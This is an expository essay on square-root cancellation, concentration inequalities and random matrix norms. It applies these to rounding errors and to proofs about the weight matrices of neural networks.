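# Square-root cancellation and the gap between typical and worst-case bounds on sums of many small terms

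## Why typical sums are small and guaranteed bounds are large

Square-root cancellation is the tendency of a sum of n terms, each of size about 1, to have size about √n, because the positive and negative terms mostly offset each other. It occurs in number theory in sums over the integers, in the rounding errors of long calculations, and in the weighted sums inside each layer of a neural network. The guaranteed bound is usually much larger, because without knowing how the terms are related, we can only be sure that the sum has size at most about n.

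Suppose we add 10,000 errors, each equal to +1 or −1. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its terms (the triangle inequality), so the total is at most 10,000 in size. This bound can't be improved without some information about the signs, because the total reaches it when all the signs agree. If a fair coin decides each sign, the total usually lies within one or two hundred of zero. Harper (2025), in *Better than squareroot cancellation in number theory*, calls the triangle-inequality bound the "trivial bound" and describes its square root, here 100, as the size that mathematicians across many fields expect of a sum whose terms oscillate.

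### Where the square root comes from

Write the errors as ε₁, …, εₙ and their total as S. Squaring the total gives

S² = (ε₁² + … + εₙ²) + (the sum of εᵢεⱼ over all i ≠ j).

The first bracket contains n terms, all equal to 1. The second contains n(n − 1) cross terms, or 99,990,000 when n is 10,000. Two independent fair coins are equally likely to agree or disagree, so each product εᵢεⱼ averages to zero. This leaves E[S²] = n, where E is the average over all outcomes of the coins. Since S itself averages to zero, E[S²] is its variance, and the result is an example of the rule that variances of independent terms add. The square root of the variance, here 100, gives the typical size of the total.

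In the worst case, all signs agree, so every cross term equals 1 and the same formula gives S² = 10,000 + 99,990,000 = 100,000,000. The whole difference between the typical size of 100 and the worst-case size of 10,000 comes from the cross terms. Because there are so many of them, an average correlation between pairs of only one in ten thousand would roughly double the variance.

The average of S² does not fully determine the typical size of S, since a total that was nearly always zero and very rarely enormous could have the same average. Harper rules this out with two short arguments. By Chebyshev's inequality, |S| reaches λ√n with probability at most 1/λ², so for n = 10,000 a total beyond 1,000 has a chance of at most 1% (sharper tail bounds make it far smaller). For a lower bound on the typical size, Harper uses the fourth power of S, whose average is at most 3n². Outcomes with S² below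 n/2 contribute at most n/2 to the average E[S²] = n, so the remaining outcomes must contribute at least n/2. The bound on the fourth power means that this contribution cannot come only from huge, very rare totals, so |S| is at least √(n/2), about 71, with probability at least 1/12. The central limit theorem puts that probability near 48% for large n. Totals very close to zero are uncommon, and the sum of 10,000 random signs lands within 5 of zero only about 4% of the time.

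Errors of unequal size also cancel, but the typical total is far below the worst case only when many of the errors are comparable in size. If the sizes are a₁, …, aₙ and the signs are random, the standard deviation of the sum is √(a₁² + … + aₙ²), while the triangle inequality gives a bound of |a₁| + … + |aₙ|. This bound is at most √n times the standard deviation, and it reaches that ratio only when all the sizes are equal. For example, one error of size 10,000 and 9,999 errors of size 1 have a worst-case total of 19,999 and a typical total of about 10,000, a gap of only a factor of two.

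### Rounding errors

Rounding errors in computer arithmetic are one example. A computer rounds the result of nearly every operation, with a relative error of at most u, the "unit roundoff" of its number format. These errors can accumulate in long calculations such as an inner product, which multiplies n pairs of numbers and adds the products. The classical error bound contains the constant nu/(1 − nu), roughly nu. The error can get that close to the bound only if every rounding error has the largest possible size and pushes the result in the same direction. In *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, Higham and Mary (2019) prove that if the rounding errors are independent and average to zero, a constant proportional to √n·u replaces nu with high probability.

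In half precision, a 16-bit format, u is about 0.0005. At n = 1,000 the classical constant is about 0.95, which is too large to guarantee even one correct digit. Higham and Mary measured errors of around 0.01, and √n·u is 0.015.

Numerical analysts relied on the square root for decades before anyone proved a general theorem about it. Slides from the *2021 Fox Prize Meeting* (2021) quote James Wilkinson's 1961 advice to replace the function of n in an error bound by something "no bigger than its square root". They also list a helioseismology problem with n = 384 million that users solved accurately in single precision. With unit roundoff u, the classical bound requires n·u < 1, so it does not exist for this problem, where n·u is about 23 and √n·u is about 0.001.

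Typical bounds treat rounding errors as random, although a computer that repeats a calculation on the same input normally repeats the same errors. In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) explains that the randomness belongs to a model of the errors, not to repeated runs. Shi built a tool that checks low-precision programs for graphics processors by testing whether their errors are larger than such a model makes plausible. The tool raised no false alarms over 33,960 runs of correct programs on each of two processors, which is fair evidence that the model describes ordinary calculations. Because the model fails on structured inputs, such as arrays of identical values, Shi included a second mode that drops the zero-average assumption and uses worst-case bounds throughout.

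### Bounds, estimates and certificates

Shi's two modes correspond to two kinds of claim. A worst-case bound is a limit that holds for every allowed choice of the terms. A typical-case estimate is the sum's size for almost all random choices of the terms. Both concern a whole family of possible sums, but a practical question is usually about one particular sum. A certificate, which is checkable evidence that a bound holds for one given instance, would settle such a question. The proof length is the number of steps needed to check the certificate.

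The sum of an explicit list of 10,000 signs is easy to certify, because anyone can add the list in 9,999 steps and get the exact total. Neither the guaranteed bound of 10,000 nor the typical size of 100 is then needed. The gap between them matters when adding the terms directly is infeasible.

A claim may cover too many inputs to check one by one. A logic circuit with 100 input bits has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion of them each second would need some 40 trillion years. However, having many inputs does not always make the worst case hard to find. The weighted sum a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, in which each xᵢ is +1 or −1, also has 2ⁿ possible inputs, but its largest value is |a₁| + … + |aₙ|, which can be computed in n steps. Such shortcuts become hard to find once later calculations combine many of these sums, because the input that makes one sum large may not make the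 next one large.

The other obstacle is that a single term can take a lot of computation. Finding the exact rounding errors in a calculation requires redoing it in higher precision, and the more accurate answer then makes a bound on the old one pointless. Computing a neural network's average performance involves both obstacles, because there are far too many inputs and each one requires a full run of the network.

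Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) defined proof length precisely for this setting in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each of their proofs that a particular network reaches a certain accuracy combines a general argument with a step-by-step record of a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the network's weights, and the record shows the calculation carried out on the actual weights. The weights alone are much longer than any reasonable general argument, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the record alone, in floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

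This gives a scale with two useless ends. An empty proof takes no computation and shows only that the accuracy is at least zero. Running the network on every input yields the exact accuracy, but soon requires an impossible amount of computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) restates the aim as a worst-case bound that is as tight as possible and takes as little computation as possible to check. These goals conflict because a shorter proof has to skip some of the calculation. Wherever it does so, the prover must assume the values that would lower the network's accuracy most, even if the network never produces those values together. The triangle inequality bounds a sum in a similar way, by allowing for the case where all the terms have the same sign.

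### Vectors, matrices and layers

We can apply these ideas to networks using a few standard measures of size. The length of a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + xₙ²). When errors have random signs, their typical total is the length of the vector of their sizes. For 10,000 errors of size 1, that length is 100.

An n × n matrix W turns a vector x into the vector Wx, whose i-th entry is the weighted sum Wᵢ₁x₁ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ. The operator norm of W is the largest possible value of ‖Wx‖/‖x‖, the factor by which W stretches x. It equals the largest of W's singular values, which are its stretching factors along n perpendicular directions. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It takes about n² multiplications to compute, while standard methods for computing the singular values take on the order of n³.

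The Frobenius norm of a matrix W is at least as large as its operator norm. The i-th entry of Wx is at most the length of the i-th row of W times ‖x‖ in absolute value. Squaring these bounds and adding them over the rows shows that ‖Wx‖ is at most the Frobenius norm times ‖x‖. The Frobenius norm can exceed the operator norm by a factor of up to √n. For example, the n × n identity matrix has operator norm 1 and Frobenius norm √n.

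The Frobenius norm squares a matrix's entries, which removes their signs, so it gives a worst-case bound on how much the matrix can stretch a vector. Consider the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both have Frobenius norm 2. The first sends the vector (1, 1) to (2, 2), stretching it by a factor of 2. The second stretches every vector by exactly √2, because its first row adds the vector's two entries and its second row subtracts them. A bound based only on the sizes of the entries must be large enough to cover the first matrix.

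*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) defines a plain multilayer network. Each hidden layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to each entry of the result, usually ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. After the last hidden layer, the network multiplies by one more matrix. Each entry of a layer's output is a neuron, and the width n is the number of neurons in a layer, so each neuron in the next layer adds up n products. In a network of width 10,000 whose products all have size 1, each neuron before its ReLU is a sum of 10,000 terms of size 1, like the earlier sum of 10,000 errors. Because ReLU never increases the size of an entry, a layer can multiply the length of its input by at most the operator norm of its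 weight matrix.

### The presumption of independence

The variance derivation used the coins at a single step, the claim that E[εᵢεⱼ] = 0. The rounding errors of an actual calculation are fixed numbers, and so are the weights of a network once training has ended. People who expect √n in such cases take the same step without coins to justify it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the rule behind it: in the absence of specific information about how X and Y relate, estimate

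E[XY] ≈ E[X]E[Y].

For two events, the corresponding guess is that the probability of both is the product of their probabilities. This guess is a default, to be revised if someone later notices a connection between the events. The mathematician Terence Tao stated much the same principle in 2012 as a "basic heuristic". The argument for this default is that someone who knows nothing about how the events are related has no more reason to guess a positive correlation than a negative one.

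For 10,000 errors that average to zero, the presumption sets each of the 49,995,000 cross terms to 0 × 0 = 0, which gives the estimate of 100. A prover can't do this, because a pattern among the signs could make the cross terms add up, and a proof has to exclude every such pattern, including those nobody has thought of. Without an argument that excludes them all at once, the prover has only the triangle inequality. Christiano and colleagues observe that a proof is for this reason typically much harder to find than an estimate, and usually needs completely different techniques.

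One example is whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 output bits, produces all zeros. If the output bits behave like independent fair coin flips, each input has probability 2⁻²⁵⁶ of doing so. If the outputs for different inputs are also independent, the chance that at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs produces all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. This estimate takes only a few lines. If such an input exists, evaluating the function on it once proves that it works. If none exists, nobody knows a proof much shorter than trying all 2²⁵⁶ inputs. The 63% accounts only for chance within the model, not for the possibility that someone discovers structure in SHA-256 that changes the answer.

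A much smaller circuit, with three input bits, illustrates such a revision. Its output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate bits is 1. Treating all the gates as independent gives each intermediate bit a probability of 3/8 of being 1, and the output a probability of 30/64. But the two intermediate bits depend on a common input, and checking all eight cases shows that the output's probability is 16/64. With 256 inputs there are too many cases to check, so the presumption of independence may be the only way to get an estimate.

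Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, argues that when mathematicians assign probabilities to unproved statements, they are judging how likely it is that reasons for those statements exist. He links this to truth by a "no-miracle" principle, roughly that surprising mathematical facts hold for a reason. On that view, a total near 10,000 would need an explanation, and a long search that finds none is evidence for a total near 100. This is a sensible account of how people judge, but it does not specify how long the search must be. Christiano and colleagues leave open the related problem of finding a precise procedure, a "heuristic estimator", that accepts sound arguments of this kind but not spurious ones.

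## Sums of random signs: how much independence is needed

The variance of the total is n if no two signs are correlated, but this only weakly limits how often the total is several times larger than √n. Concentration inequalities bound the probability that a random sum is far from its mean, and the most useful ones require more independence than the variance calculation does.

### Hoeffding's inequality

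For 10,000 uncorrelated signs, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of a total of size 500 or more to 10,000/500², or 1 in 25. If the signs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|S| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−t²/(2n)).

With n = 10,000 and t = 500 the exponent is −12.5, so the chance is at most about 7 in a million.

Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963) covers any independent terms with limited ranges. If the i-th term always lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, the total exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²). A sign has a range of 2, which gives the formula above, apart from the extra factor of 2 that the formula needs to cover totals far below zero as well. For errors of fixed sizes with random signs, the sum of the squared sizes replaces n.

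The proof starts from Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity with average m reaches the level c with probability at most m/c. Chebyshev's inequality comes from applying this to S². For Hoeffding's, we apply it to e^(λS), where λ is a positive number that we can choose later:

P(S ≥ t) = P(e^(λS) ≥ e^(λt)) ≤ e^(−λt) · E[e^(λS)].

e^(λS) is the product of the n factors e^(λεᵢ). Because the signs are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. Each factor averages (e^λ + e^(−λ))/2, and comparing power series term by term shows that this is at most e^(λ²/2). The bound is therefore e^(−λt + nλ²/2), which is smallest at λ = t/n, where it equals e^(−t²/(2n)). The same argument applied to −S bounds the other tail.

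The actual chance of a total beyond 500 is about 0.6 in a million, so Hoeffding's bound is too large by a factor of about 12, and Chebyshev's by a factor of more than 60,000. Bentkus (2004) recounts in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that nobody improved Hoeffding's 1963 bounds until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted some missing factors.

This difference can decide whether a method is practical. Moitra (2024), in *Tail Bounds*, considers a randomized test for prime numbers that gives the right answer two times in three. Repeating the test and taking the majority answer makes it more reliable. Guaranteeing a failure rate of one in ten billion takes 80 billion repetitions using Chebyshev's inequality, but about 1,700 using the Chernoff bound, a close relative of Hoeffding's inequality.

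### Uncorrelated signs with enormous totals

Chebyshev's inequality for a sum needs only pairwise independence, meaning that any two of the signs are independent. The exponential proof needs mutual independence because it multiplies all n factors. One of Moitra's exercises is an example where the difference matters.

Tossing k fair coins and recording each result as +1 or −1 gives random signs X₁, …, X_k. Multiplying the signs in each non-empty subset of the coins gives n = 2^k − 1 signs, called parities. With two coins, they are X₁, X₂ and X₁X₂. Each parity is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The product of two different parities is another parity, made from the coins that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, so it averages to zero. Two fair signs are independent exactly when their product averages to zero, so the parities are pairwise independent and their sum has variance n.

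To find the sum, expand the product (1 + X₁)(1 + X₂)…(1 + X_k). The expansion contains the number 1 and every parity once, so

S = (1 + X₁)(1 + X₂)…(1 + X_k) − 1.

With probability 1/(n + 1), all the coins show +1, so the product is 2^k and S equals n. Otherwise at least one coin shows −1, which makes a factor zero, and S equals −1.

Thirteen coins give n = 8,191 parities, one for each nonempty set of coins. If each parity is written as ±1, all 33.5 million pairs are uncorrelated, yet the total S equals 8,191 about once in 8,192 trials. Independent signs would all be +1 with probability only 2⁻⁸¹⁹¹. The typical size of S is also far below √n, which is about 90, because S is nearly always −1. Harper's bound of 3n² on the average of S⁴ fails for the parities, for which that average is close to n³.

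Peled, Yadin and Yehudayoff (2008), in *The Maximal Probability that k-wise Independent Bits are All 1*, quote an upper bound on the probability that n fair, pairwise independent signs all equal +1. The bound is exactly 1/(n + 1), and the parities reach it. When n is not of the form 2^k − 1, the maximum can be slightly lower. For our 10,000 signs it is 1/10,002, by a formula in Berend, Ernst and colleagues (2024), *Exact expressions for the maximal probability that all k-wise independent bits are 1*.

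Computer scientists create this kind of dependence deliberately. Peled and colleagues explain that a randomized algorithm can often be made deterministic if it works with pairwise independent bits. A computer can try all 8,192 outcomes of thirteen coins, but it could not try all the outcomes of 8,191 independent coins.

Even when any three signs are independent, large sums can be much more common than under full independence. For example, let the sign in row i and column j of a 100 × 100 grid be aᵢbⱼ, where the row signs aᵢ and column signs bⱼ are set by independent fair coin tosses. Any three of the 10,000 entries are independent, but the four at the corners of a rectangle are not, because their product is always +1. The total is (a₁ + … + a₁₀₀)(b₁ + … + b₁₀₀). Each factor is typically around 10 in size, so the total is typically around 100, as it would be for fully independent signs. However,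 it exceeds 500 in size about 0.2% of the time, thousands of times more often than with full independence.

The grid is a simple case of a construction that *A completion of counterexamples to the classical central limit theorem* (Raič, 2025) extends to all non-constant distributions with finite variance. For each distribution, Raič obtains terms such that any three are independent, but their rescaled sums do not approach the bell curve.

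Small tails return if larger groups of signs are independent. Suppose every group of r signs is independent, where r is even. Expanding S^r gives products of at most r different signs, so its average is the same as if all the signs were independent. *Pseudorandomness and Fourier Growth Bounds for Width 3 Branching Programs* (2014) uses this observation to prove a Chernoff-type bound. For signs, the average of S^r is at most 1·3·5·…·(r − 1)·n^(r/2), and Markov's inequality then bounds the tail. With r = 4, the chance of a total beyond 500 is at most about 1 in 200. With r = 24, it is at most about 5 in a million, slightly better than Hoeffding's bound, even though groups of 25 among the 10,000 signs may be dependent.

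### A slight correlation shared by every pair

The parities have rare disasters and no correlation. A small correlation between every pair has the opposite effect: it makes nearly every total large. If each pair of signs has correlation ρ, each of the n(n − 1) cross terms averages ρ instead of zero, and the variance becomes

n + n(n − 1)ρ = n(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.01, this is 1,009,900. Its square root is about 1,005, so the typical total is about 1,000, not 100.

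Such a correlation can come from a common cause. Suppose a hidden coin toss sets the probability of +1 to either 55% or 45%, the same for every sign, and the signs are otherwise independent. Each sign is still fair if we don't know the hidden toss, and two signs agree 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. We would need tens of thousands of observations of a single pair to notice this. But the total of 10,000 signs is near +1,000 or −1,000, with the usual fluctuation of about 100 around that value.

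When n is much larger than 1/ρ, the typical total is about n√ρ. It grows in proportion to n, as the worst case does, so adding more terms does not reduce the average error. This matters for trained neural networks, whose weights all receive updates computed from the same data.

Negative correlation reduces the typical size of the total, but a large number of signs can't all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. If every pair of n signs has correlation ρ, then ρ must be at least −1/(n − 1), because the variance of the total can't be negative. A random ordering of 5,000 plus signs and 5,000 minus signs reaches this limit, and its total is always zero.

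### Dependence that preserves the square root

Mutual independence is often hard to justify, but the exponential proof works under weaker conditions. One is that each term averages to zero given all the terms before it. Such terms are called martingale differences, and their running total is a martingale. For example, a gambler might bet on 10,000 fair coin tosses, choosing each stake, up to 1, after seeing the earlier results. The winnings depend on one another because a losing streak can change later stakes, but the next bet has an average gain of zero whatever the earlier results.

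Azuma's inequality covers this case. If the k-th term has size at most d_k, the total reaches size t with probability at most

2 exp(−t²/(2(d₁² + … + dₙ²))).

*On Concentration and Revisited Large Deviations Analysis of Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2011) notes that Hoeffding proved the bound for independent terms and Azuma later derived it for martingales. The gambler's chance of finishing 500 up or down is therefore still at most 7 in a million, whatever the betting system. To prove this, we hold all the earlier results fixed and average e^(λS) over the last toss, which contributes a factor of at most e^(λ²/2). We then do the same for each earlier toss, working back to the first. The parities do not meet the condition, because the values of X₁ and X₂ already determine X₁X₂.

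Saks, Srinivasan and Valieva (2026), in *Concentration from Product Moments via an Additional Element of Randomness*, discuss another condition, in which each term depends on some independent sources of randomness and each source influences at most Δ terms. Gavinsky and colleagues had earlier proved that the exponent in the Chernoff bound then shrinks by a factor of Δ. For our signs, this replaces t²/(2n) with t²/(2nΔ), so the total is at most about √(Δn) in size. If Δ stays fixed as n grows, the total still grows like √n.

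Blocks of identical signs show that the loss of Δ is unavoidable in general. If 10,000 signs consist of 100 independent blocks of 100 identical signs, their total is 100 times a sum of 100 independent signs, so it is typically about 1,000. A correlation of 0.01 between all pairs has the same effect. With blocks of four, the typical total is only 200, but the bound on the chance of exceeding 500 rises to about 9%.

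Dependence can also fade with time, as in a random walk on a finite set of states, where each step depends only on the current state. Nearby steps may be strongly related, but distant ones are almost independent. The mixing time T is the number of steps after which the walk's position hardly depends on where it started. Saks and colleagues recover a known bound whose exponent is inversely proportional to T, so n steps behave roughly like n/T independent ones. They consider a small group of terms chosen at random. These terms are usually far apart in time, so the strongly dependent groups matter little.

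### Heavy tails

Everything so far assumes terms of limited size. Without a limit, a few huge terms can dominate the sum even if all the terms are independent. Suppose each term has a random sign and exceeds x in size with probability x^(−a), for x ≥ 1. The largest of n such terms is usually around n^(1/a).

If a = 3, each term has variance 3 and the typical total of 10,000 terms is about 170, still on the √n scale. But large totals are much more common than Hoeffding's formula would give. A total beyond 5,000 has a probability of about 8 in 100 million, nearly all of it from cases where a single term is that large. Under a bell curve with the same variance, the probability would be below 10⁻¹⁸⁰. The exponential proof doesn't work here because the average of e^(λX) is infinite for every positive λ.

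At a = 1.5 the variance is infinite, and the total grows like n^(2/3) instead of √n. The largest of the 10,000 terms is typically around 460. At a = 1 the total grows like n, so random signs bring hardly any benefit. Rounding errors don't have this problem, since the number format limits the relative size of each one.

### Controlling many sums at once

A layer of a neural network computes thousands of sums, and a useful guarantee has to cover all of them. The simplest tool is the union bound: the probability that at least one of N events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, no matter how the events depend on one another.

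Suppose we have N sums of 10,000 random signs each and want a limit t that all of them respect with probability 99%. By Hoeffding's inequality, it is enough that 2N·e^(−t²/(2n)) = 0.01, which gives

t = √(2n ln(200N)).

The limit t is about 326 for one sum, 618 for a million sums, and 812 for a trillion. It grows roughly like √(log N) because N appears only inside a logarithm. The tail falls so fast that raising the limit from 618 to 812 makes each sum a million times less likely to exceed it, which offsets having a million times as many sums.

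Chebyshev's inequality gives t = 1,000√N for the same problem. With 100 sums, the bound is 10,000, which the triangle inequality guarantees anyway. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare make the same comparison in a coloring problem, where exponential tails lead to a logarithmic loss and a variance argument leads to a polynomial one. Pairwise independence is therefore too weak to support good bounds on many sums at once, even when it gives an adequate bound for each.

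The union bound can also be too weak when the tails are fairly small. Saks and colleagues describe an example from hashing, in which a random linear function assigns 2^ℓ keys to 2^ℓ bins. The chance that a particular bin receives at least 2^b keys is at most about 2^(−b²). The union bound multiplies this by 2^ℓ, the number of bins, so it is useful only when b is larger than about √ℓ. With ℓ = 100, it gives no information about loads below roughly 1,000. The fullest bin holds far fewer keys. Jaber, Kumar and Zuckerman proved by another method that its expected load is within a constant factor of the load under completely random assignment, which grows only slightly slower than ℓ.

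In other cases the sums are large. Suppose 10,000 random signs are divided into 100 blocks of 100, and someone who has seen the signs may flip any of the blocks. The union bound over the 2¹⁰⁰ possible choices limits every total to about 1,220. The best choice makes every block's sum positive, for a total of about 800, so the bound is reasonable. If the person may flip each sign separately, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ choices and the union bound gives a limit of nearly 12,000, which is worse than the triangle inequality's 10,000. No proof can improve on 10,000, because flipping all the negative signs gives exactly that total.

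The logarithm of the number of choices must therefore be small compared with n. A matrix allows infinitely many choices, one for each direction of its input vector, so a union bound must use a finite set of directions chosen so that every direction is close to one in the set.

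## The norm of a random matrix and of a trained one

A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix A whose entries are random signs, +1 or −1, has a Frobenius norm of √1,000,000 = 1,000, whatever the signs are. If every sign is +1, the operator norm is also 1,000, because A multiplies the all-ones vector by 1,000. But for nearly all choices of the signs, the operator norm is close to 2√1000, or about 63.

The squares of a matrix's singular values add up to its squared Frobenius norm, which is a million for a 1000 × 1000 matrix with entries of ±1. The all-ones matrix has only one nonzero singular value, and its square is the whole million. A random sign matrix spreads the million over a thousand singular values.

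A stretches a fixed unit vector x by about 32, because each entry of Ax is a weighted sum of random signs with variance 1, so ‖Ax‖² averages 1,000. For the operator norm, we may pick x after seeing the signs. This only doubles the stretch, whereas being able to flip each sign separately removed all cancellation.

### A proof using finitely many directions

An ε-net is a finite set of unit vectors such that every unit vector lies within distance ε of one of them. Vershynin (2010), in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, shows that an ε-net in n dimensions needs at most (1 + 2/ε)^n vectors. To build one, we pick unit vectors one at a time, each at distance at least ε from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. The result is an ε-net, since any unit vector farther than ε from all of them would still fit. Balls of radius ε/2 around the chosen vectors do not overlap,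 and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2 around the origin. Comparing volumes gives the bound, which is 9^n for ε = 1/4.

Write ‖A‖ for the operator norm, let x be the unit vector that A stretches most, and let x′ be a net vector within 1/4 of it. Since A stretches the difference x − x′ by at most ‖A‖,

‖Ax′‖ ≥ ‖A‖ − ‖A‖/4 = (3/4)‖A‖.

We can use a net on the output side too, as *Recent developments in non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2013) does. The length of Ax′ is the largest value of y·Ax′ over unit vectors y, and some y′ in the net gives at least three quarters of that length. So ‖A‖ is at most 16/9 times the largest value of y·Ax over the 81^n pairs of net vectors.

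For a fixed pair, y·Ax is a sum of the million signs Aᵢⱼ with weights yᵢxⱼ. The squares of these weights add up to 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality the sum exceeds t with probability at most e^(−t²/2). The union bound then gives

P(some pair exceeds t) ≤ 81^n · e^(−t²/2).

The first factor is e^(4.4n), so a t proportional to √n is enough to make the product tiny. For n = 1,000 and t = 104, the product is below e^(−1000), and the operator norm is then at most 185. A finer net with ε = 1/20 lowers this bound to about 144.

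The union bound works because the natural logarithm of the number of pairs, about 4,400, is small compared with the number of signs, one million. The proof requires only the number of pairs, not a list of them, which would be impossible to make for 10^1908 pairs. It therefore covers nearly all sign matrices but provides no efficient way to check a particular one, a problem discussed in the next section.

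The argument does not require independent entries. *Finite-time Identification of Stable Linear Systems* (2020) states that, for any random matrix, the chance that the operator norm exceeds ρ is at most (1 + 2/ε)^n times the largest chance, among directions in the net, that the matrix stretches that direction by a factor of more than (1 − ε)ρ. Dependence between entries affects this bound only through the tail bound for a single direction.

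### The exact constant

The factor of 2 in 2√n comes from a theorem of Bai and Yin. If the entries are independent with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment, the operator norm divided by 2√n tends to 1 as n grows. For an N × n matrix with N ≥ n, the largest singular value is about √N + √n and the smallest about √N − √n.

Vershynin's non-asymptotic bound holds in every dimension, whereas a limit theorem guarantees nothing at a particular size such as n = 1,000. The operator norm is at most C√n with probability at least 1 − e^(−n), where C does not depend on n. In a version for Gaussian entries with the sharp constant, the norm exceeds 2√n + t with probability at most 2e^(−t²/2). The norm of a 1,000 × 1,000 Gaussian matrix therefore exceeds 68.3 with probability at most about 7 in a million.

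The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the distribution of all the singular values of a large random matrix. For an n × n matrix, their histogram has the shape of a quarter ellipse, highest at zero and falling to zero at 2√n. This part of the spectrum is called the bulk, and a singular value clearly beyond its edge is an outlier.

### How strong a hidden pattern must be

Suppose we add the same small number to every entry of the random matrix. The added matrix has rank one, meaning it has a single nonzero singular value, s, which measures its strength. Any rank-one matrix can be written as s·uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors, so its entries are s·uᵢvⱼ. When all the entries are equal, each is s/n.

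Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations of large rectangular random matrices*, prove that such a pattern has no visible effect on the largest singular value until its strength s passes a threshold. For square Gaussian noise of variance 1, the threshold is √n. When n = 1,000, this is 31.6, which a constant pattern reaches with entries of about 0.032, roughly 3% of the noise's standard deviation. Above the threshold, the largest singular value moves out of the bulk to s + n/s. This is an instance of the BBP transition, named after a 2005 paper by Baik, Ben Arous and Péché on covariance matrices.

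To see where the threshold comes from, let X be the noise and z a singular value of X + s·uvᵀ beyond the bulk, with singular vectors a and b. Then

Xb + s(v·b)u = za and Xᵀa + s(u·a)v = zb.

Solve these equations for a and b, then take inner products with u and v. The terms that pair u with Xv nearly vanish, because the pattern is unrelated to the noise. This leaves

u·a = sφ(z)(v·b) and v·b = sφ(z)(u·a),

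where φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − σ²) over the singular values σ of X. An outlier therefore requires sφ(z) = 1. Far from the bulk φ(z) is close to 1/z, and it rises as z approaches the edge, but only to 1/√n. If s is below √n, no z outside the bulk satisfies the equation. If s is larger, the Marchenko–Pastur law supplies the relation nφ² − zφ + 1 = 0, and substituting φ = 1/s gives z = s + n/s.

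The top singular vector reveals the pattern only gradually. Its squared inner product with u is about 1 − n/s² above the threshold and about zero below it. For n = 1,000 and a constant pattern:

| Size of the pattern's entries | Strength s | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 30 | 63 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 40 | 65 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 70 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 110 | 0.90 |

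A pattern of strength 50 barely changes the Frobenius norm, raising it from 1,000 to about 1,001. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) gives the threshold as σ(mn)^(1/4) for an m × n matrix whose noise has standard deviation σ.

Someone who already suspects a constant pattern can find a much weaker one by adding up all the entries. The noise in that total has standard deviation 1,000, and a pattern with entries of 0.005 shifts it by 5,000. The pattern's strength is 5, far too small to affect the largest singular value. The threshold for the largest singular value is higher because it involves searching all directions at once.

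The theorem assumes that the pattern is unrelated to the noise. This may not hold in training, because what a network learns depends on its random starting weights. Outliers can still emerge in a similar way. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) analyzes a solvable model of training in which an informative outlier leaves the bulk either after a single update or later, depending on the step size and the variance of the initial weights.

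### Bulk and outliers in trained networks

In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) compared weight matrices before and after training. Their main example, MLP512, is a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons that sorts small color images into ten classes. They looked most closely at the 512 × 512 matrix leading into the second hidden layer. Its initial singular values followed the Marchenko–Pastur law. After training, most of them still fitted a slightly more flexible version of the law, and a few larger ones lay above its upper edge. Most singular vectors also looked like Gaussian noise, but those belonging to the largest singular values did not.

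This suggests that training leaves most of the matrix random and puts the learned structure in a few large components. But a matrix can have a random-looking spectrum without being random. A diagonal matrix whose entries are the singular values of a random sign matrix has exactly the same spectrum as that matrix, although each of its outputs depends on a single input.

Thamm and colleagues found that a layer can learn with almost no change in its spectrum. They trained a version of MLP512 so that its weights stayed close to their starting values. The spectrum of its second layer hardly changed, yet the network classified 50.4% of test images correctly, against 55.2% for the ordinary version. Restoring that layer's initial weights reduced accuracy to 42.3%. They also tested the gaps between neighboring singular values in 22 layers of eight trained networks, including the large image classifiers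 AlexNet and VGG19, and never rejected the random-matrix prediction. The gaps matched the prediction both in the barely changed network and in one whose weights changed a lot, so this test is a poor guide to how much a layer has learned.

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, show clearer departures from randomness. Each block of a transformer has query matrices, which help control how information moves between positions in a text, and an attention-output matrix, which processes the result. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) examined BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B in *Small Singular Values Matter*. In all three models, query matrices had more and larger outliers than attention-output matrices. In block 10 of Pythia, the singular values of the attention-output matrix stayed inside the Marchenko–Pastur range.

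To check whether the outliers correspond to anything in the data, Staats and colleagues also compared each matrix's singular vectors with the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary. In an up-projection of BERT, the outliers' singular vectors had overlaps above 0.5 with at least one of these directions, while random vectors in 768 dimensions would reach only about 0.1. This held for singular values both above and below the law's range.

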